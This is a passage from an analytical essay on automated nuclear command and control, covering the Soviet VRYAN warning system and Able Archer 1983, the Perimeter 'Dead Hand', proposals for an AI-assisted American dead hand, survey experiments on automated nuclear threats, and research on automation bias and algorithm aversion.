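The likelihood ratio introduced earlier shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a station would send an alarming report with a probability of 90 per cent if the West were preparing an attack and 80 per cent if it were not. Each report would multiply the odds of an attack by only 1.125, and twenty independent reports would multiply them by about ten. But if headquarters believed each report doubled the odds, it would conclude that twenty had multiplied them by about a million. The reports were also not independent, because the stations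 were all answering the same instructions.

According to a CIA study (1997), the KGB abandoned its usual caution and proper methods in collecting these warning signs and relied heavily on East German intelligence. The study also traces Soviet fears to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941.

It is unknown whether the stations' reports changed the computer's score, because the Board had no access to the individual data. Some mistaken information did reach Soviet planners. Warsaw Pact sources said the Pershing II, a new American missile due in West Germany in late 1983, had a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

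### The exercise of November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used new procedures and simulated moving forces through every stage from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. KGB instructions had described NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable stage in immediate preparations for an attack, so the exercise imitated one of the signs that KGB officers were looking for.

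KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to report on alerts at American bases and to check for signs of an attack. The Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence flights, considerably more than during earlier Able Archers. Soviet air units that the Board examined stopped all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They also moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

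Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air forces had raised their alert and recommended that American forces not do the same. The Board called his advice fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him that the Soviet Union might fear an attack. A rule that answered every Soviet alert with an American one would have given Moscow the evidence of a planned attack that it was looking for.

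American analysts disagreed for years about how frightened Soviet leaders were. According to the National Security Archive's summary, a CIA analysis of December 1983 concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 reached similar conclusions. The Board thought those estimates far too confident, given how little the United States knew about Soviet decision-making. But in December 1988, after the evidence about VRYAN had been accepted in another estimate, analysts still objected that Soviet leaders had not taken some precautions that would have made sense if they expected a surprise attack.

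An intelligence effort on this scale would have been an odd way to stage propaganda, since most of it was secret and even US analysts doubted that Moscow had meant the instructions to leak. But the Soviet Union did not mobilise on a large scale. The evidence better fits a leadership that thought an attack possible and wanted to be ready for it than one convinced that an attack was coming. The CIA later found that the Kremlin also exploited the scare for domestic political purposes, which is compatible with this reading because leaders can exaggerate a fear that they partly share.

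### Whether a rule can measure intent

The likelihood ratio of a warning sign depends on how often the sign appears in ordinary times, which observers can measure, and on how often it would appear before an attack. Suppose unusually large movements of gold occur in 5 per cent of ordinary months. If they would also occur before 90 per cent of nuclear attacks, seeing one multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. If attackers would hide their plans from bankers, so that gold moved no more than usual, seeing one leaves the odds unchanged. Without a past nuclear attack to study, an analyst has no way to tell which of these cases is right.

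VRYAN had the same problem on a larger scale. Its designers had no example from which to set 40,000 weights or to decide that the danger began at 40. The Soviet Union fell to 45 without being attacked, which is equally consistent with a threshold of 40, a threshold of 20 or no threshold at all. The designers took their factors from the Second World War, but those factors show what helps a state win a long conventional war, not why a government would start a nuclear one. The years from 1945 to 1949 are a more relevant precedent. The United States was then the only state with nuclear weapons, a far more decisive advantage than any it had in 1984, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union.

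Governments have to judge their enemies' intentions anyway, and defenders of such models can argue that an explicit rule is easier to criticise than a leader's hunch. For example, someone could have asked the KGB's analysts where the number 40 came from. This argument is more persuasive where people are free to object. The London officers had objections and still sent the reports Moscow wanted.

A simpler use for a rule is to flag unusual activity. The Soviet suspension of flights in November 1983 was worth noticing, and an expert system with a list of normal activities could have flagged it. Deciding what it meant was harder, because the same preparations could have been for an attack, retaliation or an exercise.

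The Board recommended that analysts list a few possible explanations, roughly estimate how likely each is, and separately assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an American analyst could have thought it unlikely that Soviet leaders feared an attack and still have advised against provocative exercises because the danger of being wrong was so great. A rule-based system could keep such a list and stop analysts from dropping an explanation too early.

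The method is safe only when the precaution has few drawbacks and does not alarm the other side. A Soviet analyst could have used the same reasoning to argue for striking first, on the grounds that even a small chance of an American attack was intolerable. The two cases differ in how much harm each precaution would do if the fear were mistaken, which an analyst can judge without knowing the enemy's intent.

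Even in hindsight, the Board could not determine whether the Soviet forces on alert in November 1983 had been preparing to strike first or only to strike back, though it had read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews.

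## Automatic transmission of orders and automatic retaliation

During the 1983 scare, Soviet engineers were already working on Perimeter, a system to get a launch order through even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By then, both superpowers had automated much of the work of carrying out an order, which is less controversial because a person has already made the decision.

### Carrying out a decision

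The American Strategic Automated Command and Control System, or SACCS, sends launch orders to the forces. A person has to start it, but Horowitz and colleagues write that it could then keep transmitting even if an attack destroyed the command centres. They say it came into use in 1968, while John Borrie, in a chapter of Boulanin's collection, gives the date as 1963 and notes that the system still used floppy disks in 2016. The Soviet Union had an automated broadcast network for the same purpose.

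An attack could also wreck cables and radio masts, but a rocket could still transmit orders from high above the ground. A transmitter 1,000 kilometres up can reach receivers about 3,400 kilometres away before the curve of the Earth blocks the signal, compared with about 20 kilometres for one on a 30-metre mast. The United States had a rocket relay called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which officers would launch to broadcast the order in flight. According to Borrie, the United States never made it part of an automatic retaliation system because it feared an accident.

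Computers can also change a missile's target quickly. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues, citing a 1996 article by Blair, report that each country could reverse this for its whole missile force in ten seconds, which made the gesture easier to accept. An American missile launched by accident would reportedly head for coordinates in the middle of the ocean, whereas a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would revert to its wartime target in the United States.

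| System | What a person does | What then happens without a person |
|---|---|---|
| SACCS | Starts the transmission | The network delivers the order, even if an attack destroys the command centres |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | Launches the rocket | The rocket broadcasts the order in flight |
| American retargeting | Orders the change to wartime targets | Computers reset the whole missile force in about ten seconds |
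| Russian retargeting | Launches a missile, with or without a flight plan | A missile without a plan reverts to its wartime target |

This machinery leaves less time and fewer steps in which someone might notice that an order was a mistake, although none of it can decide to start a war.

### Perimeter, condition by condition

Petr Topychkanov, who wrote the chapter on Russia in Boulanin's collection, traces Perimeter to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty restricted missile defences, so the Soviet Union had to deter an American first strike by making sure it could retaliate, which required both commanders and missiles to survive. The government ordered work on Perimeter to begin in 1974.

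*The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that on 13 November 1984 a command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. About forty minutes later, an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan, launched by a radio signal from the rocket. Western satellites recorded the launches, but nobody saw anything unusual in them. Perimeter entered service the next year.

In most accounts, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a bunker if someone has activated the system, sensors indicate nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and contact with the General Staff has ceased.

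The leadership was to activate the system in a crisis. Borrie describes a preliminary command that allowed the nuclear forces to accept a later launch order. While the system was off, a faulty sensor could not trigger anything.

The sensors measured light, radiation, ground shaking and air pressure. An earthquake could affect one of these, but a nuclear explosion would affect them all. The system detected explosions rather than approaching missiles, so the sunlight that misled the Soviet satellites in September 1983 would not have satisfied this condition.

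Perimeter then checked whether anyone in authority was still there. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it waited a set period of between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. Topychkanov describes a longer series of checks. The system requests a yes or no from the General Staff, which consults the supreme commander if possible. If there is no reply, the request goes to the "nuclear briefcase" and then to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which run the land-based missiles.

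If nobody answered, a few officers deep underground would receive the authority to launch, bypassing the normal chain of command. They would fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch codes to missile silos and, according to Borrie, to submarines and bombers.

Requiring all three conditions makes a mistaken launch much less likely, but the conditions are not fully independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a month of crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something other than an attack triggers the sensors, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all contact with the leadership is down at that moment. The chance of both is 1 in 10 million. But the accidental explosion of a warhead near Moscow could trigger the sensors and cut contact with the leadership at the same time. If one in ten false signals had such a cause, the chance of both would rise to about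 1 in 100,000. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war could begin, along with a false alarm from early-warning sensors and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

It is hard to say how much protection the duty officers would provide. Horowitz and colleagues count them as a human in the loop because they would have to act before anything launched. The journalist David Hoffman, whom Borrie quotes, suspects that officers drilled to follow a checklist would simply follow it, calling each "just another cog". An officer in a sealed bunker would have much less information than Petrov had in 1983, and the silence from Moscow would seem to confirm that the leadership was dead.

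### What the witnesses disagree about

Much of the Soviet testimony comes from interviews that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, conducted with former officers and officials during the Soviet collapse and in the years just after. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects them. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes the study as evidence that Soviet leaders understood how catastrophic nuclear war would be, even while they prepared to fight one. The witnesses and later historians contradict each other about Perimeter.

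| Account | Did the system enter service? | Who takes the last step? |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev | Yes | Unclear, because they are ambiguous about how much was automatic |
| Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov | No, although the Soviet Union investigated a dead-hand system and may have developed one | Unclear, because they may mean a fully automatic version |
| Pavel Podvig | Only the command rockets did | Presumably the commanders who order the rockets to launch |
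| John Borrie | Yes, in 1985 | Duty officers in a bunker |
| Petr Topychkanov | Yes, in 1985 | Authorised people can cancel at any stage, but if nobody replies the system begins retaliation |

The four Soviet witnesses may all be right. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Danilevich and Surikov might have been denying only that a fully automatic system entered service. In that case, the Soviet Union would have considered a machine that could launch without human help, rejected it, and built one that handed the decision to officers in a bunker. This seems the most likely explanation, but it does not settle whether the sensors were ever connected. Podvig's edited book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001) says that the full system was never activated, but Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, described it in 2009 as fully operational.

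The argument about whether Perimeter worked is also partly about what the name covers. Borrie, following Podvig, uses "Perimeter" for the command rockets and "Dead Hand" for the wider arrangement that could have used them. Topychkanov uses "Perimeter" for the whole system and avoids "Dead Hand" because he has never found that name in open Russian-language sources.

The disagreement about the human role is more serious. Topychkanov says that Perimeter keeps a human in the loop but also allows "fully automated operation", and his description includes no duty officers who must approve the launch. If silence is enough to begin retaliation, people are only on the loop. He also says that Perimeter can put itself on alert when its sensors confirm an attack, which would remove the safeguard of prior activation described in the other accounts.

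Perimeter's current state is also uncertain. According to Topychkanov, Russia froze the system in 1995 without dismantling it, and some of its equipment became outdated. This is hard to reconcile with Yarynich's statement in 2009 that Russia was continuously upgrading it. In 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed that it was operational again, but Russian officials never explained why they had revived it. Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the same force, said in November 2018 that it was working and had been improved. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) cites Russian media reports that the system uses some form of AI, but those reports do not show whether AI would have any part in a launch.

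### Whether guaranteed retaliation makes leaders wait

Some of the people who worked on Perimeter say it was supposed to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a 2009 *Wired* article in which Yarynich and a Soviet arms designer, Alexander Zheleznyakov, give this explanation. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that the Soviet Union would retaliate if the attack was real.

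The secrecy around Perimeter supports this account. The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about the system, as it probably would have if the aim had been to frighten American leaders. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders even if it was kept secret. Still, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov had an interest in making their work look benign, and no one has produced a case in which a Soviet leader waited because of Perimeter.

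The argument holds only if leaders are tempted to launch early because they fear losing the ability to retaliate. That fear was real in the early 1980s. Borrie writes that Soviet leaders worried about an American first strike that would kill them and destroy most of their missiles, after which the missile defences proposed by President Reagan would stop the rest.

Perimeter also has to remove most of that fear, and here the argument is weaker. It could replace dead commanders, but it could not replace destroyed missiles. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a leader thinks that an attack is under way with probability *p*. Waiting costs *L* if the attack is real, and launching costs *C* if it is not. Launching then looks better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when

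*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If waiting during a real attack would do as much harm as launching on a false alarm, the leader launches when an attack seems more than 50 per cent likely. If Perimeter removes three-quarters of the harm from waiting, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and many doubtful warnings no longer justify a launch. But if most of that harm comes from losing missiles, and Perimeter removes only a quarter of it, the threshold rises to 57 per cent.

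The second case seems closer to the Soviet position. By the American estimate mentioned earlier, a surprise attack in the early 1980s would have left the Soviet Union able to deliver only about a quarter of the warheads its plans required, and Perimeter would not have changed that. Perimeter entered service several years before the Cold War ended, but Topychkanov writes that launch on warning remained the main principle of Soviet nuclear planning until then.

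Even a working system could lose this benefit if the forces it commands become too small or too vulnerable. Esin warned that Perimeter would no longer be effective if the United States left the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and placed such missiles in Europe, because few Russian weapons would survive a first strike. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Topychkanov adds that the Soviet Union had more than 39,000 warheads in 1985, while Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, of which some 1,420 were operationally deployed. He concludes that the warheads left after an American attack would not be enough for mass retaliation. That conclusion depends on how many warheads count as "mass" retaliation, since about 140 would still reach the United States if only a tenth of those deployed survived and got through.

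Finally, Perimeter must remove more risk than it adds. A false alarm from a sensor is enough to make launch on warning dangerous, whereas Perimeter requires both an apparent nuclear explosion and a loss of contact. The trade-off is probably worthwhile if Perimeter leads leaders to wait rather than launch on warning, but if they activate it and still plan to launch on warning, they face both risks.

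### The proposal for an American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed a system that would act on a warning, without waiting for explosions. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president less time to respond. These included stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and might arrive six minutes after launch.

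They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept many deaths before responding. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place its own fast missiles near Russia and China, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out.

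Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their proposed system would be far more than a "dead man" switch, because it would choose the response from its own assessment of the attack. Comparing it with Perimeter makes it look safer than it is. Perimeter looks for nuclear explosions and then checks whether the leadership is alive, whereas the American system could launch while the president was alive and before any weapon had exploded.

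*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up the plan as giving AI control of the launch button. Jack Shanahan, then the general in charge of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, strongly supported military AI, but Klare reports that he answered "No. We do not" to the claim that America needed such a system.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) challenged the premise that the time to respond to an attack was running out. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on an intercontinental missile, is slower than an ordinary warhead over a long flight, so it would give the president more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but Soviet submarines could also have fired them during the Cold War. The argument is strong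 for these weapons but less complete for a hypersonic cruise missile launched close to the coast, which is the source of the six-minute figure.

O'Brien also doubted that the machine could handle the information it would receive. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but they admitted that it learns by playing repeatedly, which is impossible with nuclear war. O'Brien added that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and then destroy some of them. A system that often stopped because data were missing would not save time, and one that ignored the gaps might act on a false picture.

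He suggested cheaper ways to keep a president or a successor in command, such as more mobile command posts and the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight. Submarines could also carry a sealed letter telling the captain what to do if the government was destroyed. The letter would serve much the same purpose as Perimeter, but a submarine captain could take days to find out whether the country still existed.

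*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) gives a more detailed proposal. Soon after taking office, the president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

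They wrote that this approach "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority", but in automatic mode nobody decides whether the attack is real. The president would have decided in advance how to respond to, for example, a large attack on missile silos, but not whether such an attack was happening. The false data on NORAD's screens in November 1979 would have closely matched one of the prepared scenarios.

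As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each stage, and a person would step in if they did not. A system that also compared each sensor's own readings would probably have rejected the 1979 data, as the officers did. But the algorithms could all be wrong together if they used the same faulty data. They could also disagree during a real attack. If each of three algorithms independently recognised 95 per cent of real attacks, all three would recognise only about 86 per cent. In the rest, roughly one real attack in seven, the decision would return to a president who now had even less time.

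The most persuasive part of the proposal is having presidents go through their options in advance, which needs no automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would be learning on the job in the worst possible conditions. Preparation would help with this, provided the president remained free to reject the prepared options. Standing orders would once have sent American missiles to China regardless of what China had done, which shows what can happen when nobody is left to reconsider a response prepared in peacetime.

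Lowther and McGiffin also mention an older American device, a system on some early B-52 bombers that would detonate their nuclear bombs if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. Once armed, it needed no further human decision. But the crew already had orders to attack, so the system is a precedent for carrying out an order automatically, not for deciding to retaliate.

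### Threats that nobody can call off

Telling an enemy that retaliation is automatic can make a threat more credible, which is a different purpose from reassuring one's own leaders. Suppose a state threatens nuclear war over something less than its own survival. Carrying out the threat could destroy the state, so its opponent may expect it to back down. If a machine will launch regardless of what the leader wants at that moment, the opponent can no longer count on the state backing down.

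Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, develop this argument from the work of the strategist Thomas Schelling. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and the other driver, seeing this, has to give way. Leaders can commit themselves in other ways, such as by staking their reputation on a public threat, but then a person still has to decide to launch.

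The argument assumes that a human leader might relent. That is doubtful after a large nuclear attack on the leader's own country, and the threat to retaliate is already credible in that case. A leader might more plausibly relent when the threat is meant to support a conquest. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. The attempt failed, and researchers who doubt the value of nuclear threats often cite it. Automation would therefore add the most credibility to threats made by aggressors.

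It also assumes that nobody can turn the machine off. The people who design and activate such a system would probably want a way to stop it, and an opponent might then wait for them to do so. The more reliably they can stop the machine, the less it adds to the leader's own threat. Topychkanov claims that authorised people can cancel Perimeter at any stage. If so, Perimeter is safer but poorly suited to this kind of threat.

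Automatic retaliation can deter an opponent only if the opponent believes that the system exists. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is in software, whose effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis. A state that automated its forces but could not prove it would lose the ability to back down without strengthening deterrence. Publishing the code would not solve the problem, because an enemy might find a weakness in it and would still not know whether the real system ran the same code. Even a convincing demonstration would not rule out a change to the system soon afterward.

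Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that verification would be extremely difficult and that states would be tempted to bluff, but they think the threat could work without full proof. Intelligence agencies might find supporting evidence, and a leader who announced the system publicly would lose credibility if the claim proved to be a lie. Opponents might also be more likely to believe a dictator who distrusts the army or a leader who is losing a war. Their argument is reasonable, since even a modest chance of nuclear war can make a government cautious. But it also means that a bluff could work almost as well as a real system, which weakens the case for building one.

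A threat must also leave the opponent a safe way out. If the machine might launch by mistake, giving in does not remove the danger. The opponent's reason to comply depends on the difference between the chance of nuclear war if it resists and the chance if it complies, and an unreliable machine raises both. If each side automates its threats, neither can back down to avoid war.

### Experiments with British politicians and the public

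No state has openly used an automated launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied such threats with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the ambiguous version, Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

Respondents then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed the line. In the automated version, Russian AI systems would launch the weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The other version had no such automation. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the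 automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom saw each explicit version. Its text stated plainly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. This may have exaggerated the contrast, so the second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left those sentences out. The third used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Because the sample was small, each MP saw both explicit versions, in random order.

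When the threat was explicit, 56 per cent of respondents in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 35 per cent when it was ambiguous. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But explicit threats also made people see Russia as more dangerous, increased their willingness to raise defence spending and reduced their support for nuclear disarmament.

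In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line was 20 per cent with automation and 10.9 per cent without it. The second study also found that automation made the threat more believable. Willingness to back down was greater too, but that effect was not statistically significant.

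The MPs responded differently.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, not automated | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to whether the MPs believed the threat, and it did not significantly affect their fear of an accident either. But in the sample of 117, they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people.

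This fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making threats more believable. Even in the first public study, the change in belief accounted for only a little over a quarter of the change in willingness to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

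In the first study, automation increased the public's estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch by just over 13 points if NATO stayed behind the line. This was slightly more than the increase in the estimated chance of a launch if NATO crossed the line. By the respondents' own estimates, automation did not make backing down any safer relative to resisting, yet it made them keener to back down. They may have been reacting to the general danger, or they may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way.

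Most of the effect on the MPs came from stating the nuclear threat openly. An explicit threat without automation moved them 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and adding automation raised this to 0.56. A leader could therefore get about 70 per cent of the effect without giving up any control. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects of automation as modest and stress that many respondents did not change their minds.

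A survey also cannot reproduce a crisis in which ministers consult advisers and allies and can negotiate with Moscow. All the respondents were British and were judging a threat from Russia, so other countries might react differently. The scenario described the system as "artificial intelligence", although its trigger was a simple if-then rule. The experiments did not test whether the same rule, plainly described, would have frightened people as much.

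The most important limit is that respondents did not have to judge whether the system was real, because the intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real government would have to judge this itself, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of that uncertainty to future research.

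## Distrust and over-trust of automated advice

The British surveys measured how people react to an enemy's automation. Officers and leaders also have to decide how much to rely on their own side's automation, and they can trust it too much or too little.

### Telling good reliance from bad

Automation bias means trusting a machine too much. Its opposite is a trust gap, the refusal to rely on a machine that performs better than people do. Horowitz treats both as failures of calibration, the match between what people expect of a technology and what it can do. He thinks automation bias tends to come first, while the technology is new and exciting and its users expect too much and look less carefully for errors. The trust gap tends to follow, when the technology has improved faster than its reputation and people refuse useful help.

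An officer who follows a machine's advice can get a bad result without having trusted the machine too much. Suppose the machine is right in 95 cases out of 100, an officer working alone is right in 85, and the officer has no other evidence. The officer is then right to follow the machine, although doing so will turn out badly one time in 20. Following the machine is automation bias if the officer could have checked its advice and did not, or saw contrary evidence and ignored it.

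Rejecting a more accurate machine can also be correct. If the machine's five errors were all false alarms and the officer's 15 were all missed attacks, a state that could retaliate after an attack might sensibly prefer the officer.

Skill loss is a separate problem, because an operator may rightly suspect that the machine is wrong but no longer be able to do the job without it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence missile for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that operators who mostly watch a machine are slower to notice that something is abnormal and slower to take over, and that they may lose basic skills (Hawley, 2017). They need practice, which a warning to be more sceptical would not provide.

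All these distinctions depend on knowing how well the machine performs. Engineers can measure this when it tracks aircraft or detects rocket launches, but not when it judges whether a nuclear attack is under way. Nobody can therefore show that a leader who distrusts such a judgement has a trust gap.

### Following a machine that is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives detailed results for what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could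 make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

The session included 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88, no advice on six and a wrong instruction on six. Students made an error of omission if they missed an event because the aid gave no advice, and an error of commission if they followed a wrong instruction.

| Average number handled correctly | Without the aid | With the aid |
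|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct advice | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 events with no advice | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall than students without it, but much worse when the aid failed. They followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

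The students did this even though, on average, they underestimated the aid, judging it to be right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Knowing that a machine is fallible is evidently not enough to make someone check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

The aid's value depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When the aid gave correct advice or none, students who had it handled about nine more events correctly than students working alone, but they also followed about four wrong instructions. The aid does more harm than good if following a wrong instruction is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as mishandling an ordinary event. The ratio would be far higher for acting on a false warning of nuclear attack.

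Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, working either alone or in pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, or 54 per cent. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone, although their rate should have fallen to about 29 per cent if both members had checked independently and either could have stopped the action. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each one made a significant difference.

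Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students given ordinary training, but both groups missed the same number of events when the aid was silent.

The result for pairs suggests caution about relying on a two-person rule, since two officers looking at the same wrong display are not independent checks. But the experiment was not a close test of such a rule, because the second student was also doing multiplication problems and only the first could press the buttons, whereas missile crews need both officers to act.

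Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias decision making performance high tech cockpits* that making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An officer who later explains why an alarm seemed convincing could therefore sincerely misremember the evidence.

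### Abandoning a machine that is better

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied unwarranted distrust of algorithms in five experiments with 2,367 people. In most of the experiments, people predicted how well business students had done from their applications, and in the others they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

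People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the first task and nearly twice as large in the second. But participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 who saw both the model and a person perform, 83 per cent saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even the participants who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

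Mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, seeing the model perform lowered average confidence in it from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while participants' own mistakes did not significantly lower their self-confidence. Participants also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, so resistance may be strongest among people whose judgement a machine would replace.

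Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This is compatible with Dietvorst's results. In Dietvorst's first experiment, people had more confidence in the model than in themselves if they had not seen it perform, but not if they had seen its errors.

Different circumstances may explain why Skitka's students followed a machine they knew was flawed while Dietvorst's participants abandoned a better one. Dietvorst's participants made a single, unhurried choice after seeing the model's record. Skitka's students had about ten seconds to react to a gauge while also steering. The same military could make both mistakes, with planners rejecting a useful system in peacetime and busy officers accepting any advice from an approved system in a crisis.

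### From volunteers to officers

Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research from January 2026 in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on them even when they knew the answer was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study from February, a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them "no closer to the truth". Both studies concern chatbot users in general, not officers judging an attack.

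Experiments like these can show that a mistake is possible, but they are less reliable for predicting how often officers would make it. Students risk a few dollars at most and have not spent months learning how the equipment fails. Politicians are more like the people who would decide, but the British MPs were answering a survey rather than deciding in a crisis.

Skitka's aid was nearly always right, so students had good reason to get used to following it, whereas every warning of a nuclear missile attack on a superpower has so far been false. Officers who know this history have a strong reason to doubt a new one, which may be partly why Petrov and the American duty officers rejected their alarms. Officers have much less reason to doubt the routine parts of the system, such as the program that identifies satellites, and an error there could reach them unnoticed.

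### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot missile system is a better guide to how trained crews behave in war. It needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. Three airmen died, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). By Hawley's count, these were two of only 11 engagements.

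Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. There was little else at that height to hit by mistake, and in a nuclear war its users would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it anyway against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because those engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system and cut its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, and an investigator who read it after the 2003 shootings told him that it had predicted everything.

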